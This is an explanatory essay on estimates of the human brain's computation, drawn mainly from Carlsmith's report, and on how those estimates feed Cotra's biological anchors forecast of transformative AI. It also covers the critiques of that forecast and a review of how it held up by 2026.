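In the simplest model, a spike arriving at a synapse raises or lowers the receiving cell's voltage by a fixed amount, called the synapse's weight. Computing this change takes one addition, or one FLOP. The addition can be low-precision because synapses are not very precise. One study estimated their precision at no less than 4.7 bits, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be enough, compared with 32 bits in a standard FLOP.

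A real synapse is more complicated. Its effect on the receiving cell builds up and fades over some milliseconds, and Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP per spike to model that. Many synapses also release their signalling molecules on only some of the spikes that reach them, so a faithful model would have to include chance. Carlsmith uses 100 FLOP per signal as his high figure, to cover both of these and leave something spare. The two ends of his range are then

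low: 10^14 synapses × 0.1 signals per second × 1 FLOP = 10^13 FLOP/s

high: 10^15 synapses × 1 signal per second × 100 FLOP = 10^17 FLOP/s

The low end of the range combines three low choices, and the high end combines three high ones. Using 170 trillion synapses outside the cerebellum and Lennie's rate of 0.16 spikes per second gives 2.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s at one FLOP per signal and 2.7 × 10^15 at 100 FLOPs per signal. These figures fall in the lower half of the range, mainly because the firing rate is low.

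These figures assume that a synapse needs no computation between spikes. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at fixed intervals. With one operation per synapse every millisecond, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as counting signals. Carlsmith regards the extra work as an engineering inefficiency, and he is surely right for a synapse with a fixed weight, since it contributes nothing between spikes. The assumption is less safe if something inside the synapse keeps changing between spikes, although a program can often calculate a steady decay in one step when the next spike arrives.

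### Decisions to fire

A neuron also has to turn its inputs into spikes. Carlsmith compares how much computation several models of this step require, using a round figure of 10^11 neurons. With 86 billion neurons, each total would be 14 percent lower.

| Model | What it keeps | What it leaves out | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, the simplest unit | A weighted sum of inputs, with negative totals set to zero | Single spikes, the cell's recent history, dendrites | 100 | 10^13 |
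| Izhikevich's model | Spikes, their timing, and how firing adapts | Separate ion channels, dendrites | 13,000 | About 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model | Ion channels | Dendrites | 1.2 million | About 10^17 |
| Deep network imitating one neuron | The effects of dendrites, to the millisecond | Learning, and the mechanism itself | 2 × 10^10 | About 10^21 |

The ReLU (rectified linear unit) is a standard component of artificial neural networks. Its output represents an average firing rate and doesn't include the timing of individual spikes. Carlsmith assumes one operation every 10 milliseconds.

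Eugene Izhikevich's model follows two quantities, the cell's voltage v and a slower recovery variable u, as they respond to an input I:

rate of change of v = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I

rate of change of u = a × (b × v − u)

When v reaches a peak, the model registers a spike and resets both quantities. With different constants, it can reproduce many firing patterns of real neurons, such as firing quickly at first and then slowing down under a steady input. It takes 13 FLOP per millisecond. An even simpler "integrate-and-fire" model, which adds up inputs until they reach a threshold, takes 5 to 13 FLOP per millisecond and can't produce most of these patterns, so the added realism requires little extra computation.

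The Hodgkin-Huxley model calculates the currents through a neuron's ion channels, the pores that let charged particles in and out and so produce the spike. Its basic form treats the cell as one compartment with a single voltage. Izhikevich estimates that simulating a tenth of a millisecond takes 120 FLOP, nearly a hundred times as many as his own model needs for the same interval. He also argues that the two kinds of model differ only by a change of coordinates. If so, most of the extra computation isn't needed to reproduce when a neuron fires.

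The last row is the network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained to imitate a simulated rat neuron. The detailed simulation it imitates, which calculates a separate voltage for each of many sections of the cell, needs more computation. Carlsmith puts it at very roughly 10^24 FLOP/s for a whole brain.

One way to choose between these models is to compare how well they predict the behavior of real neurons. Simple spiking models have predicted 60 to 82 percent of the predictable spikes in pyramidal cells kept alive in a dish. But the experimenters injected current directly into the cell body, bypassing any processing in the dendrites. It is also unclear how accurate a model needs to be, because nobody knows what most neurons' spikes are for. Carlsmith's best guess is that a Hodgkin-Huxley model of every neuron would be more than the brain's abilities require, and he thinks many computational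 neuroscientists would agree. He therefore uses 10^17 FLOP/s as the high figure for firing decisions and 10^13 FLOP/s as the low one.

Firing decisions take as much computation as signals at synapses in the table, even though synapses outnumber neurons by at least a thousand to one. This is because the table counts computation for every neuron at every time step, whether or not it fires, but for a synapse only when a spike arrives. Sarpeshkar instead counts 1,200 FLOP each time a neuron spikes, enough to run the Hodgkin-Huxley model for one millisecond. At 0.1 to 1 spike per second, 10^11 neurons would then need only 1.2 × 10^13 to 1.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Counting per spike rather than per time step can therefore change the estimate a thousandfold or more, even with the same neurons and equations.

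### How much do dendrites add?

Carlsmith considers dendrites the largest source of uncertainty in how much computation firing decisions require. Inputs that arrive close together on one branch can reinforce each other, and the three models in the table that require the least computation don't include this effect.

Dario Amodei, who was advising Open Philanthropy at the time, suggested a reason why the extra cost might be small. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs. A model without dendrites performs 1,000 additions and one nonlinear step, such as applying a threshold, for which Carlsmith allows 10 FLOP. That makes 1,010. Now give the neuron ten branches, each of which adds up 100 inputs and applies its own nonlinear step before passing the result to the cell body:

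10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOP

The richer model requires only 11 percent more computation. Because dendrites form a tree, a neuron can't have more branching points than inputs, which limits how many steps it can perform at branches. Even if each of the 1,000 inputs had its own branch, the computation required would rise only about twelvefold.

The argument works when a model processes every input at every time step, but Carlsmith's estimate for synapses counts only the spikes that arrive. A neuron with 1,000 inputs, each receiving one spike per second, gets about one spike per millisecond. A model of this neuron without dendrites needs about 11 FLOP per millisecond. A hundred dendritic branches that each take a nonlinear step every millisecond would add 1,000 FLOP, raising the total about ninetyfold. The total stays low only if a branch with no new input needs no calculation, or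 if a handful of branches is enough, which several neuroscientists told Carlsmith they expected.

The deep network's figure of 10^21 FLOP/s is also less convincing than it was in 2020, because Spieler and colleagues have since matched the same simulated neuron using fewer than 10,000 parameters. If each parameter takes one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, that is at most 2 × 10^7 FLOP/s per neuron, or 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. This is still above Carlsmith's range, but about 500 times lower than the deep network's figure.

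### Learning and the brain's other signals

No one knows what rule the brain uses to learn, so Carlsmith collected estimates of how much computation several candidates would take. Under a Hebbian rule, a synapse strengthens or weakens depending on the activity of the two neurons it joins, and each update takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP. Training a network by gradient descent, the method used for most artificial networks, takes roughly twice as much computation as running it without learning. In a more elaborate model by Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi, each synapse has several linked variables that change at different speeds, which helps stop new memories from overwriting old ones. This model might take 2 to 30 times as much computation as one with a single number per synapse.

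Some changes to synapses happen too rarely to matter to the estimate. In adult mice, only 3 to 5 percent of dendritic spines, the small bumps where many synapses sit, appear or disappear over two weeks. Energy use also suggests that learning requires less computation than ordinary signalling. Lennie estimates that signalling takes 54 percent of the energy used by the neocortex, so if computation is proportional to energy use, including learning would less than double the total. That assumption is very uncertain, because a process can use little energy and still take a lot of computation to simulate.

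Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per signal for learning, which again gives at most 10^17 FLOP/s. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to him that the brain may also learn by adjusting its ion channels. These greatly outnumber synapses, so a model that tracked each one would require much more computation.

The fourth term covers everything else that carries signals, including glia. There is good evidence that some glia do more than support neurons. In zebrafish, glia called astrocytes track evidence that the fish's actions are failing, then trigger a change in behaviour. But the human brain has only about as many glia as neurons, and a non-neuronal cell uses about 3 percent as much energy as a neuron. If modelling a glial cell took as much computation as modelling a neuron, including glia would at most roughly double the computation estimated for firing decisions.

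Slow chemical messengers called neuropeptides should take even less computation to model, since a nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release one packet of them. Carlsmith is less sure about electrical synapses, through which current flows directly between cells. A model may have to update these every millisecond. If chemical synapses carry one signal per second, electrical synapses would have to be much more than a thousand times rarer to be negligible. He leaves them out mainly because neuroscientists treat them as minor.

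Three terms of up to 10^17 FLOP/s each add up to at most 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith considers that figure too precise for numbers this rough and gives the overall range as 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

### Reasons the range could be too high

Counting a machine's small components can greatly overestimate its computation. A V100 chip has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 cycles per second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might assume one FLOP per transistor per cycle and get 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, but the chip delivers about 10^14. The estimate would be about 200,000 times too high, because each FLOP takes thousands of transistors.

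Synapses might be like transistors in this respect. Recordings suggest that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varies along only about ten dimensions, so the neurons may be duplicating one another's work to overcome noise. A computer without that noise could represent each of these ten quantities once. Carlsmith finds such reasons for going below his range more convincing than the reasons for going above it. But if a model of neurons and synapses leaves out something essential, it could fail to reproduce the brain's abilities at all, however little computation it needs.

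### Checks from energy and communication

Physics offers a possible ceiling on the estimate. Landauer's principle says that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of energy as heat, which depends on the temperature T and on Boltzmann's constant k. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this minimum is

k × T × ln 2 = 1.38 × 10^−23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^−21 joules

A brain running on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If each useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit, and one FLOP is enough to imitate it, 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain. A conventional 8-bit operation erases at least eight bits, which lowers the figure to about 10^21 FLOP/s.

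Neither assumption follows from the principle. In theory, a computer can do almost any calculation while erasing very few bits, by keeping enough information to run each step backwards. The better argument is that nothing in the brain looks nearly that efficient. A single cortical spike releases 10^10 to 10^11 times kT. Even one molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel, releases about 25 times kT, and the brain uses at most about 2 × 10^20 of these molecules per second. Paul Christiano, another of Carlsmith's advisers, was very confident that the brain needs at least ten of them to do the equivalent of one FLOP, which gives a ceiling of 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. These arguments are about biology and depend little on Landauer's principle. They suggest that the detailed simulation at 10^24 FLOP/s calculates far more than the brain itself does.

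The other check is based on how fast information moves through the brain. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) uses traversed edges per second, a benchmark that times a computer as it searches a large random network of points and links. If neurons are the points, synapses are the links and each arriving spike crosses one link, the human brain's rate is between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 links per second. That was up to ten times the performance of supercomputers at the time.

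Eight supercomputers that AI Impacts examined performed about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each edge they traversed per second. If brains had the same ratio, they would perform roughly 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. This estimate provides little independent check on the mechanistic method, because both start from the same count of spikes at synapses. They differ only in the multiplier. AI Impacts multiplies the count by the supercomputer ratio of several hundred, while Carlsmith multiplies it by 1 to 100, based on what synapses do. Brains may not share the supercomputer ratio, because evolution was under no pressure to balance wiring against arithmetic the way supercomputer designers do.

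### Emulating a brain in more detail

In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the cost of emulating a brain, which means running a copy of its workings on a computer. They gave a figure for each level of detail, several of which Carlsmith quotes:

| Level of detail | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 |
| Individual spiking neurons | 10^18 |
| Metabolome (concentrations of the cell's small molecules) | 10^25 |
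| States of protein complexes | 10^27 |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 |

An informal poll at a workshop on emulation favoured a level between spiking neurons and the metabolome, whose estimated computation differs by seven orders of magnitude. The workshop's attendees were not a random sample of neuroscientists. Carlsmith also suspects an error in the figure for spiking neurons, because the method used elsewhere in the table would give 10^15 components × 10 FLOP × 1,000 steps per second, or 10^19 FLOP per second.

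Emulating a brain is also harder than matching what it can do. To preserve one person's memories and character, a copy may need to include details that don't affect how well a machine writes software or recognizes faces. The higher rows are therefore poor estimates of the computation that human-level AI would need.

### What Carlsmith concludes

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, considers it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would let a computer match the human brain at its tasks, given the right software, which could be very hard to create. He puts the probability that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10 percent. Both probabilities are his own judgments, formed after consulting more than 30 experts. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, warns that these experts may have leaned towards low estimates.

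Neither statement gives the computing power "equivalent" to a brain, and Carlsmith doubts that "equivalent" has one clear meaning here. He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is steel. A planner can ask how many bricks would be enough to carry the same traffic, but asking how many bricks the steel bridge equals makes little sense.

Carlsmith's figures also assume that the computer has all the memory and bandwidth it needs, which in practice may be harder to supply than the arithmetic. With one byte for each of 10^14 synapses, the weights alone would fill the memory of more than 3,000 V100s. At 10^14 signals per second and one FLOP per signal, a single V100 could do the arithmetic. But if the computer has to fetch a one-byte weight for every signal, it must move 10^14 bytes per second, and a V100 can move only about 10^12, so it would take about a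 hundred V100s to supply the data. A machine that reaches 10^15 FLOP/s may therefore still be unable to run a program that works like a brain. Carlsmith accepts this and says that one can't tell from his figures alone which computers would match human performance.

### Where the error comes from

The table shows how much each quantity could change the estimate. The neuron range runs from the average count in the five women's brains that Lent's group studied to the higher totals from stereology.

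| Quantity | Plausible range | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in a human brain | 67 to 120 billion | 1.8 |
| Synapses | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10 |
| Signals per synapse per second | 0.1 to 1 | 10 |
| Operations per signal | 1 to 100 | 100 |
| When to update a synapse | At each signal, or every millisecond | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| FLOP/s per neuron for firing decisions | 100 to 2 × 10^10 | 200 million |

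The uncertainty in the number of neurons is a quarter of an order of magnitude, and the uncertainty in the cost per neuron is 8.3. If the two errors are independent, they combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

√(0.25² + 8.3²) ≈ 8.304 orders of magnitude

A perfect neuron count would narrow the range by about 1 percent, to 8.3. If the computation per neuron were known to lie within Carlsmith's four orders of magnitude, a perfect count would narrow the range by about 2 percent. Measuring brain size more accurately would help even less, because it could improve the estimate only by improving the neuron count.

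Neuron counts are much more useful for comparing two brains than for estimating the computation of one. If a chimpanzee's neuron takes as much computation to model as a human's, the computation per neuron cancels out of the ratio, and most of the remaining error comes from the counts.

Maps of the brain's wiring, called connectomes, mainly improve the estimate in the second row. Recent electron microscopy, including work from 2025, suggests that the top of the usual range is about three times too high. But a wiring map doesn't show how often each connection carries a signal or how much detail a model of that connection needs. Biologists have had a wiring map of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986, but as of 2020 no simulation behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations. A shortage of FLOP/s does not seem to have been the main obstacle.

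The last row has by far the largest error, which large recordings of working neurons could reduce. If researchers took a network like the model of mouse visual cortex in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* and kept shrinking it until its predictions got worse, they would have a measurement of how much computation is needed per neuron for at least one piece of cortex.

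## Using brain compute to forecast AI: biological anchors

Moravec forecast when a computer as fast as a brain would become cheap, but not how much computation it would take to train an AI system to run on one. Training is the process in which a machine-learning system adjusts itself to fit examples, and training compute is the total FLOP this takes. A biological anchor is a quantity from biology that a forecaster uses to guess the training compute of human-level AI.

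The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), which draws on Carlsmith's estimate of brain compute, also made for Open Philanthropy. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, and when a developer could afford it.

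### From a brain to a training run

Cotra's central figure for the human brain is 10^15 FLOP/s. She guessed that a transformative model would need ten times as much, because the AI designs of 2020 seemed less efficient than the brain. She measured the model's compute in FLOP per "subjective second", the time a model takes to process as much data as a person handles in one second. A language model processes three or four words in that time. A model that reads a thousand times faster than a person can therefore use a thousand times as many FLOP/s and still have the same FLOP per subjective second.

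She then estimated the number of parameters, the values a network learns in training. Based on the networks of 2020, she assumed about 30 FLOP per parameter per subjective second, which gives about 3 × 10^14 parameters for a model running at 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. Larger networks need more training examples, and she assumed the number of examples grows as the 0.8 power of the number of parameters.

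The last quantity is the effective horizon length. This is roughly how much experience the model needs before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. When a model learns to write grammatical English, every word gives feedback, so the horizon is about a second. If it has to learn how to master a new profession over several months, one example might last for months. Training compute is then

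FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per example × number of examples

Cotra split the possible horizons into short (around 32 seconds), medium (around 9 hours) and long (around a year). For the medium horizon, her median works out as roughly

10^16 × 32,000 seconds × 10^14 examples ≈ 3 × 10^34 FLOP

The brain estimate affects two factors in this product. If the brain does ten times as much computation as Cotra thought, the model needs ten times as many FLOP per subjective second. It also has ten times as many parameters, so it needs about six times (10^0.8) as many examples. Training compute therefore rises about 60-fold.

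Cotra called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. A real task mixes skills that play out over seconds with skills that play out over years, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mix. In one of her models, a fixed fraction of the training examples goes to the shortest skills, the same fraction of the remainder goes to the next shortest, and so on. Lowering that fraction from 80 percent to 20 percent raises the average horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years, making it about 150,000 times longer.

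### Lifetime, genome and evolution

The three horizon lengths give three "neural network" anchors. Cotra added three more that rely on other facts of biology.

The lifetime anchor treats growing up as the training run. If a person takes about a billion seconds (32 years) to reach peak productivity, the brain has by then performed

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

That is only ten times the compute that DeepMind had used for AlphaStar, its StarCraft-playing system. Cotra raised the figure a thousandfold, largely because machines learn from far more data than people do. The language model GPT-3 was trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar had played for 10,000 lifetimes. She then gave less weight to amounts of compute that companies could already afford, reasoning that if so little were enough, someone would have built a transformative model. This moved the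 median to 10^28.

A commenter on *No, human brains are not much more efficient than computers* defends the lifetime anchor, arguing that learning within a lifetime is a better analogy for training than evolution is. The genome then corresponds to the program that sets up the learning. The analogy may be right for people, but we can't use it to work out how many lifetimes of data a machine needs.

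The genome anchor assumes that a model needs only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. The rationale is that evolution searched through compact genomes that build large brains, and perhaps engineers could search in the same way. The model would still run at 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, so each parameter would take part in about 13 million operations per subjective second, far more than in any ordinary network. If training examples last about five years on average, the median estimate of training compute is 3 × 10^33 FLOP.

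Cotra doubted the genome anchor and tested it on a smaller case. A mouse's genome is about as long as a human's. If genome size set the cost of training, a developer could train a model a tenth the size of a mouse brain to learn new video games as well as people do for about $2 million. Under her neural network assumptions, the same model would cost about $200 million. Nobody had trained such a model by 2020 despite various attempts, which she took as substantial evidence against the anchor.

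The evolution anchor adds up the computation in the nervous systems of our ancestors, on the assumption that AI developers search no more efficiently than natural selection did. Nervous systems have existed for about 600 million years, or roughly 10^16 seconds. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor computed about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm with some 7,500 synapses, and that 10^21 of these ancestors were alive at any time:

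10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

The figure in the report is 10^41, but the blogger Scott Alexander gave it as 10^43 in his 2022 post on the report and as 10^45 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). It depends on the same kind of conversion, from a nematode's synapses to FLOP/s, though not on the size of the human brain. The population figure is a weaker point, since our ancestors were fish, reptiles and mammals for most of that time, and these were surely far less numerous than worms, though each had a much bigger brain. The estimate also leaves out the computation needed to simulate the world in which the animals competed.

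| Anchor | Median training FLOP | Cotra's weight | If the human brain does ten times more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 10 times more |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% | About 60 times more |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 10 times more |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | About 60 times more |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% | About 60 times more |
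| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | No change |

The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that every anchor is too low. A tenfold error in the brain estimate shifts the required compute by a weighted average of about 1.5 orders of magnitude across the six anchors.

### From training compute to a date

According to a summary by the research group Epoch AI, Cotra projected three trends to turn compute estimates into a date. The price of computing halves every 2.5 years, until it has fallen by six orders of magnitude. Better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years. Spending on a single training run jumps between 2020 and 2025, then doubles every two years until it reaches 1 percent of the GDP of the largest country.

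A rough version of the calculation starts from AlphaStar, which took about 10^23 FLOP and cost about $1 million to train. Twelve halvings in the price of compute by 2050 add 3.6 orders of magnitude, and about twelve doublings in algorithmic efficiency add another 3.6. Raising the budget from $1 million to 1 percent of US GDP, about $200 billion, adds 5.3. The total is 12.5 orders of magnitude, so a training run in 2050 would be equivalent to about 3 × 10^35 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. This is a little above the median for the medium horizon, which is in the middle of Cotra's range. Her full calculation gave an 8 percent chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100, with a median of 2052.

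### Comparing human designs with nature's

The tenfold gap between the brain and the model needs its own justification, because neuroscience doesn't measure how efficient an AI design is. Part of Cotra's evidence was a brief investigation in which Paul Christiano compared human technologies with their natural counterparts. He found that the technologies tend to use energy 10 to 1,000 times less efficiently and to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times more to manufacture. Cotra compared running a brain to energy use and a lifetime of learning to manufacturing, which is another reason she raised the lifetime anchor more than the others.

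This evidence included comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. It suggested that human designs are about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than nature's, give or take one. In 2026, David Schneider-Joseph pointed out that hardly any of the comparisons involved machine learning, so the same exercise would have produced much the same answer twenty years earlier or later. Alexander quoted him in *Open Thread 422*.

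The adjustment comes out the same in 2000 and 2020, but twenty years of algorithmic progress at roughly the 30 percent a year Cotra assumed reduces the compute required by a factor of about 190. The adjustment therefore can't be right for both years, which is a serious flaw in a model that adds algorithmic progress from 2020 onwards. Alexander asked whether everyone who had studied the report had missed this flaw.

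Cotra had a second line of evidence that does depend on the date, and would have come out differently in 2000. As Alexander explained in *Biological Anchors*, she compared existing AI systems with animals whose brains seemed to do a similar amount of computation. The framework predicted that the models of 2020 would be much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees, which she thought was not obviously wrong. However, this comparison has every problem of ranking species by brain size, and it also requires deciding whether a language model is more intelligent than a bee.

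### Objections to anchoring on the brain

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of advanced AI for decades, rejected the method altogether. In Alexander's summary of the argument, an AI has to use some specific algorithm, and there is no reason to expect that algorithm to be about as efficient as the brain's. Yudkowsky also rejected the evolution anchor, on the grounds that scientists and natural selection design things too differently for the compute used by evolution to indicate how much scientists would need.

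Yudkowsky wrote his critique as a dialogue, in which a fictional Open Philanthropy replies that the model already has a term for algorithmic progress and isn't very sensitive to it. He answered that even a modest change of method, well within deep learning, would upset the calculation if it cut the compute needed by more than half every two years. He also argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s to succeed, researchers would probably find better ones first.

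He is right that the brain's FLOP/s do not determine how much compute a machine needs, and Carlsmith did not offer his figure as a minimum. The objection is a reason to widen the range in both directions, but it doesn't provide a different estimate. Only the argument about researchers finding better methods favours an earlier date.

Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for setting bounds, as he argued in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Cotra's argument for an upper bound is fairly strong. She gave a 90 percent chance that the amount of computation in the evolution anchor, or less, would be enough, partly because AI had already done so much with so little computation. By her figures, the whole AlphaStar run used less computation than our ancestors'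 nervous systems performed in one second at the time of the earliest animals with neurons, which were something like tiny jellyfish. If the anchors only set bounds, though, the median of 2052, which is the figure most people remembered, needs some other support.

In *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, a review of the draft, the economist David Roodman mainly criticized its "ecumenical" approach, in which Cotra gave some weight to each of several rival hypotheses. Averaging helps when there are several noisy measurements of the same quantity. But the anchors are competing accounts of what training resembles, and at most one is right, so the average mainly reflects how plausible Cotra found each one.

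Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, argued that the report was little more than the assumption that Moore's law continues, meaning here that computing keeps getting cheaper. If computing gets cheap enough, even an extremely expensive method eventually becomes affordable. Alexander replied that this was only one of many background assumptions, and that working out what follows from it was still useful.

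The rough sum above partly supports both of them. Cheaper computing provides only 3.6 of the 12.5 orders of magnitude by 2050, less than spending does. Without cheaper computing, a 2050 run would be equivalent to about 8 × 10^31 FLOP, enough for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors but well below the medians of the other four. Nostalgebraist's more important criticism turned out to be one made almost in passing, that Cotra had spent the least time on algorithmic progress and had based her forecast of it on one paper about image classifiers.

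### How the forecast fared

In a review published in February 2026, Alexander judges that Cotra's framework held up well but that the date she forecast was about twenty years too late. He relies on a 2025 check by John Crox, who compared the assumptions in Cotra's report and in Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to it with data from Epoch AI.

| Growth per year | Expected | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest training runs | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
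| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

The 2.8 follows from the other two expected rates. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the shortfall. From 2020 to 2026, the gap between the two growth rates compounds to a factor of about 700.

Cotra's estimate came mainly from a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate, with compute halving every two to three years. She reasoned that researchers improve fastest on narrow tasks with clear scores, whereas nobody could directly measure progress towards a transformative model.

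Alexander explains the error by saying that matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few improvements left to find, whereas progress at the frontier is much faster. That can't be the whole explanation, because progress was also faster on ImageNet, the same collection of photographs. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* examined a hundred computer vision models on it and found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, or increasing it 2.5-fold a year. Some evidence of faster progress was also available in 2020. Schneider-Joseph notes that Hernandez and Brown had found halving times between 25 days and six months on other tasks, many of them harder.

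The source of the threefold annual gain is still unclear, even to forecasters who project it forward. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer, since better training data also reduces the compute needed for a given ability. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates a two- to threefold gain from one well-known innovation, which activates only part of a network at a time, and a combined gain of less than 1.5-fold from five others. Each innovation provides a one-time gain, so a threefold gain every year requires a steady supply of new ones.

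Alexander argues that correcting the growth rates is nearly enough to rescue the forecast, because Davidson's model gives a date of about 2030 after Crox's update. But the new growth rates alone moved the date for full automation of the economy only from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change came from lowering the estimate of the compute required from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32. Crox based the lower figure on his estimate that the systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks. Davidson had taken his requirement from the biological anchors, as *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains, so part of the correction was to replace the brain with current AI as the starting point.

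Alexander also argues that the choice of anchor matters little, because the extremes cancel out and the most plausible anchor is near the middle. This is true of the average, but Cotra's medians for the short and long horizons differ by seven orders of magnitude. Covering that gap would take nearly thirteen years at 3.6-fold annual growth and nearly seven at 10.7-fold.

He rules out the short horizon because, by early 2026, AI systems could do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours, yet had not transformed the world. This confuses Cotra's horizon, which is the length of a training example, with the time a task takes a person, which is what the research organisation METR measures in the data he uses. Developers had built these systems largely by training them to predict the next word, so their success at tasks lasting hours suggests that skills learned over short horizons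 transfer to longer ones. This supports the short horizon, though the systems' later training on longer tasks weakens that evidence.

A rebuttal that appeared soon after the review rejects Alexander's favourable verdict. It argues that AI progress sped up partly because developers let models compute for longer before answering. GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. On this view, developers began to use computation in a way that Cotra's model didn't measure, as Yudkowsky had warned. Yudkowsky told Alexander in response that this was exactly the kind of change he had meant.

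The rebuttal also objects to the report's style of estimation. An estimate that multiplies five factors is useful even if each is wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, because the product is typically wrong by less than a factor of five. But if one factor has no connection to the answer, careful work on the others can't help. The rebuttal's example is nematodes, whose computation had no bearing on how humans evolved. This example is partly unfair, because Cotra used nematodes as a stand-in for small ancestors, but the general objection is harder to answer.

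The two sides mostly disagree about growth rates. Nobody can check the anchors until someone trains a transformative model and counts the FLOP, so a forecast could have the wrong compute requirement even if correcting its growth rates makes it accurate.

In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, noticed that Cotra had used wide distributions for the brain's FLOP/s and the horizon length, but single values for the rates at which computing gets cheaper and algorithms improve. Her range of forecast dates was therefore too narrow, and it left less than a 10 percent chance of dates as early as many forecasters now expect.

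### Where training runs stand now

The largest training runs of 2020 used about 10^23 FLOP. Growth of 3.6-fold a year takes that to about 2 × 10^26 in 2026. Epoch AI's estimates for two 2025 models are consistent with this, at more than 10^26 FLOP for GPT-4.5 and about 5 × 10^25 for GPT-5. The largest runs have used over a hundred times the 10^24 FLOP that Cotra estimates a brain performs while growing up.

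Comparing them with her anchors requires adding the gains from better algorithms. Six years of 10.7-fold annual growth gives about 1.5 × 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms. This exceeds the lifetime median and is about a seventieth of the short-horizon median. At the same pace, runs would reach the short-horizon median around the end of 2027 and the medium-horizon median in 2031.

In 2022, Cotra also moved her median earlier, to 2040, which she attributed mostly to further thought and discussion rather than to events. In a New York Times discussion early in 2026, she considered human-level AI very likely within ten years but expected only limited effects by 2030.

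### What an error in the brain estimate does to the date

If effective compute grows by a constant factor each year, the delay that an error causes is

years = error in orders of magnitude ÷ log10(growth per year)

A tenfold error in the compute required moves the forecast date by 1.8 years if compute grows 3.6-fold a year (1 ÷ log₁₀ 3.6), and by just under one year if it grows 10.7-fold. A tenfold error in brain compute has the same effect under the lifetime and genome anchors, where the requirement is proportional to the brain's FLOP/s. Under the neural network anchors, it shifts the requirement by 1.8 orders of magnitude, which moves the date by 3.2 years at the slower growth rate and 1.7 years at the faster.

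The table applies this to the ranges for the human brain from the previous section. Each entry is the difference in date between the lowest and highest estimates.

| Source of error | Orders of magnitude | Proportional, 3.6-fold growth | Proportional, 10.7-fold growth | Neural network anchors, 3.6-fold | Neural network anchors, 10.7-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of neurons (67 to 120 billion) | 0.25 | 5 months | 3 months | 10 months | 5 months |
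| Carlsmith's range for the whole brain | 4 | 7 years | 4 years | 13 years | 7 years |
| Cost per neuron, from the simplest model to the deep network | 8.3 | 15 years | 8 years | 27 years | 15 years |

Even on the least favourable assumptions, the dispute over how many neurons a human has changes the forecast date by less than a year. The compute needed to model each neuron can shift the date by four to thirteen years within Carlsmith's range, and by decades across the full range of models.

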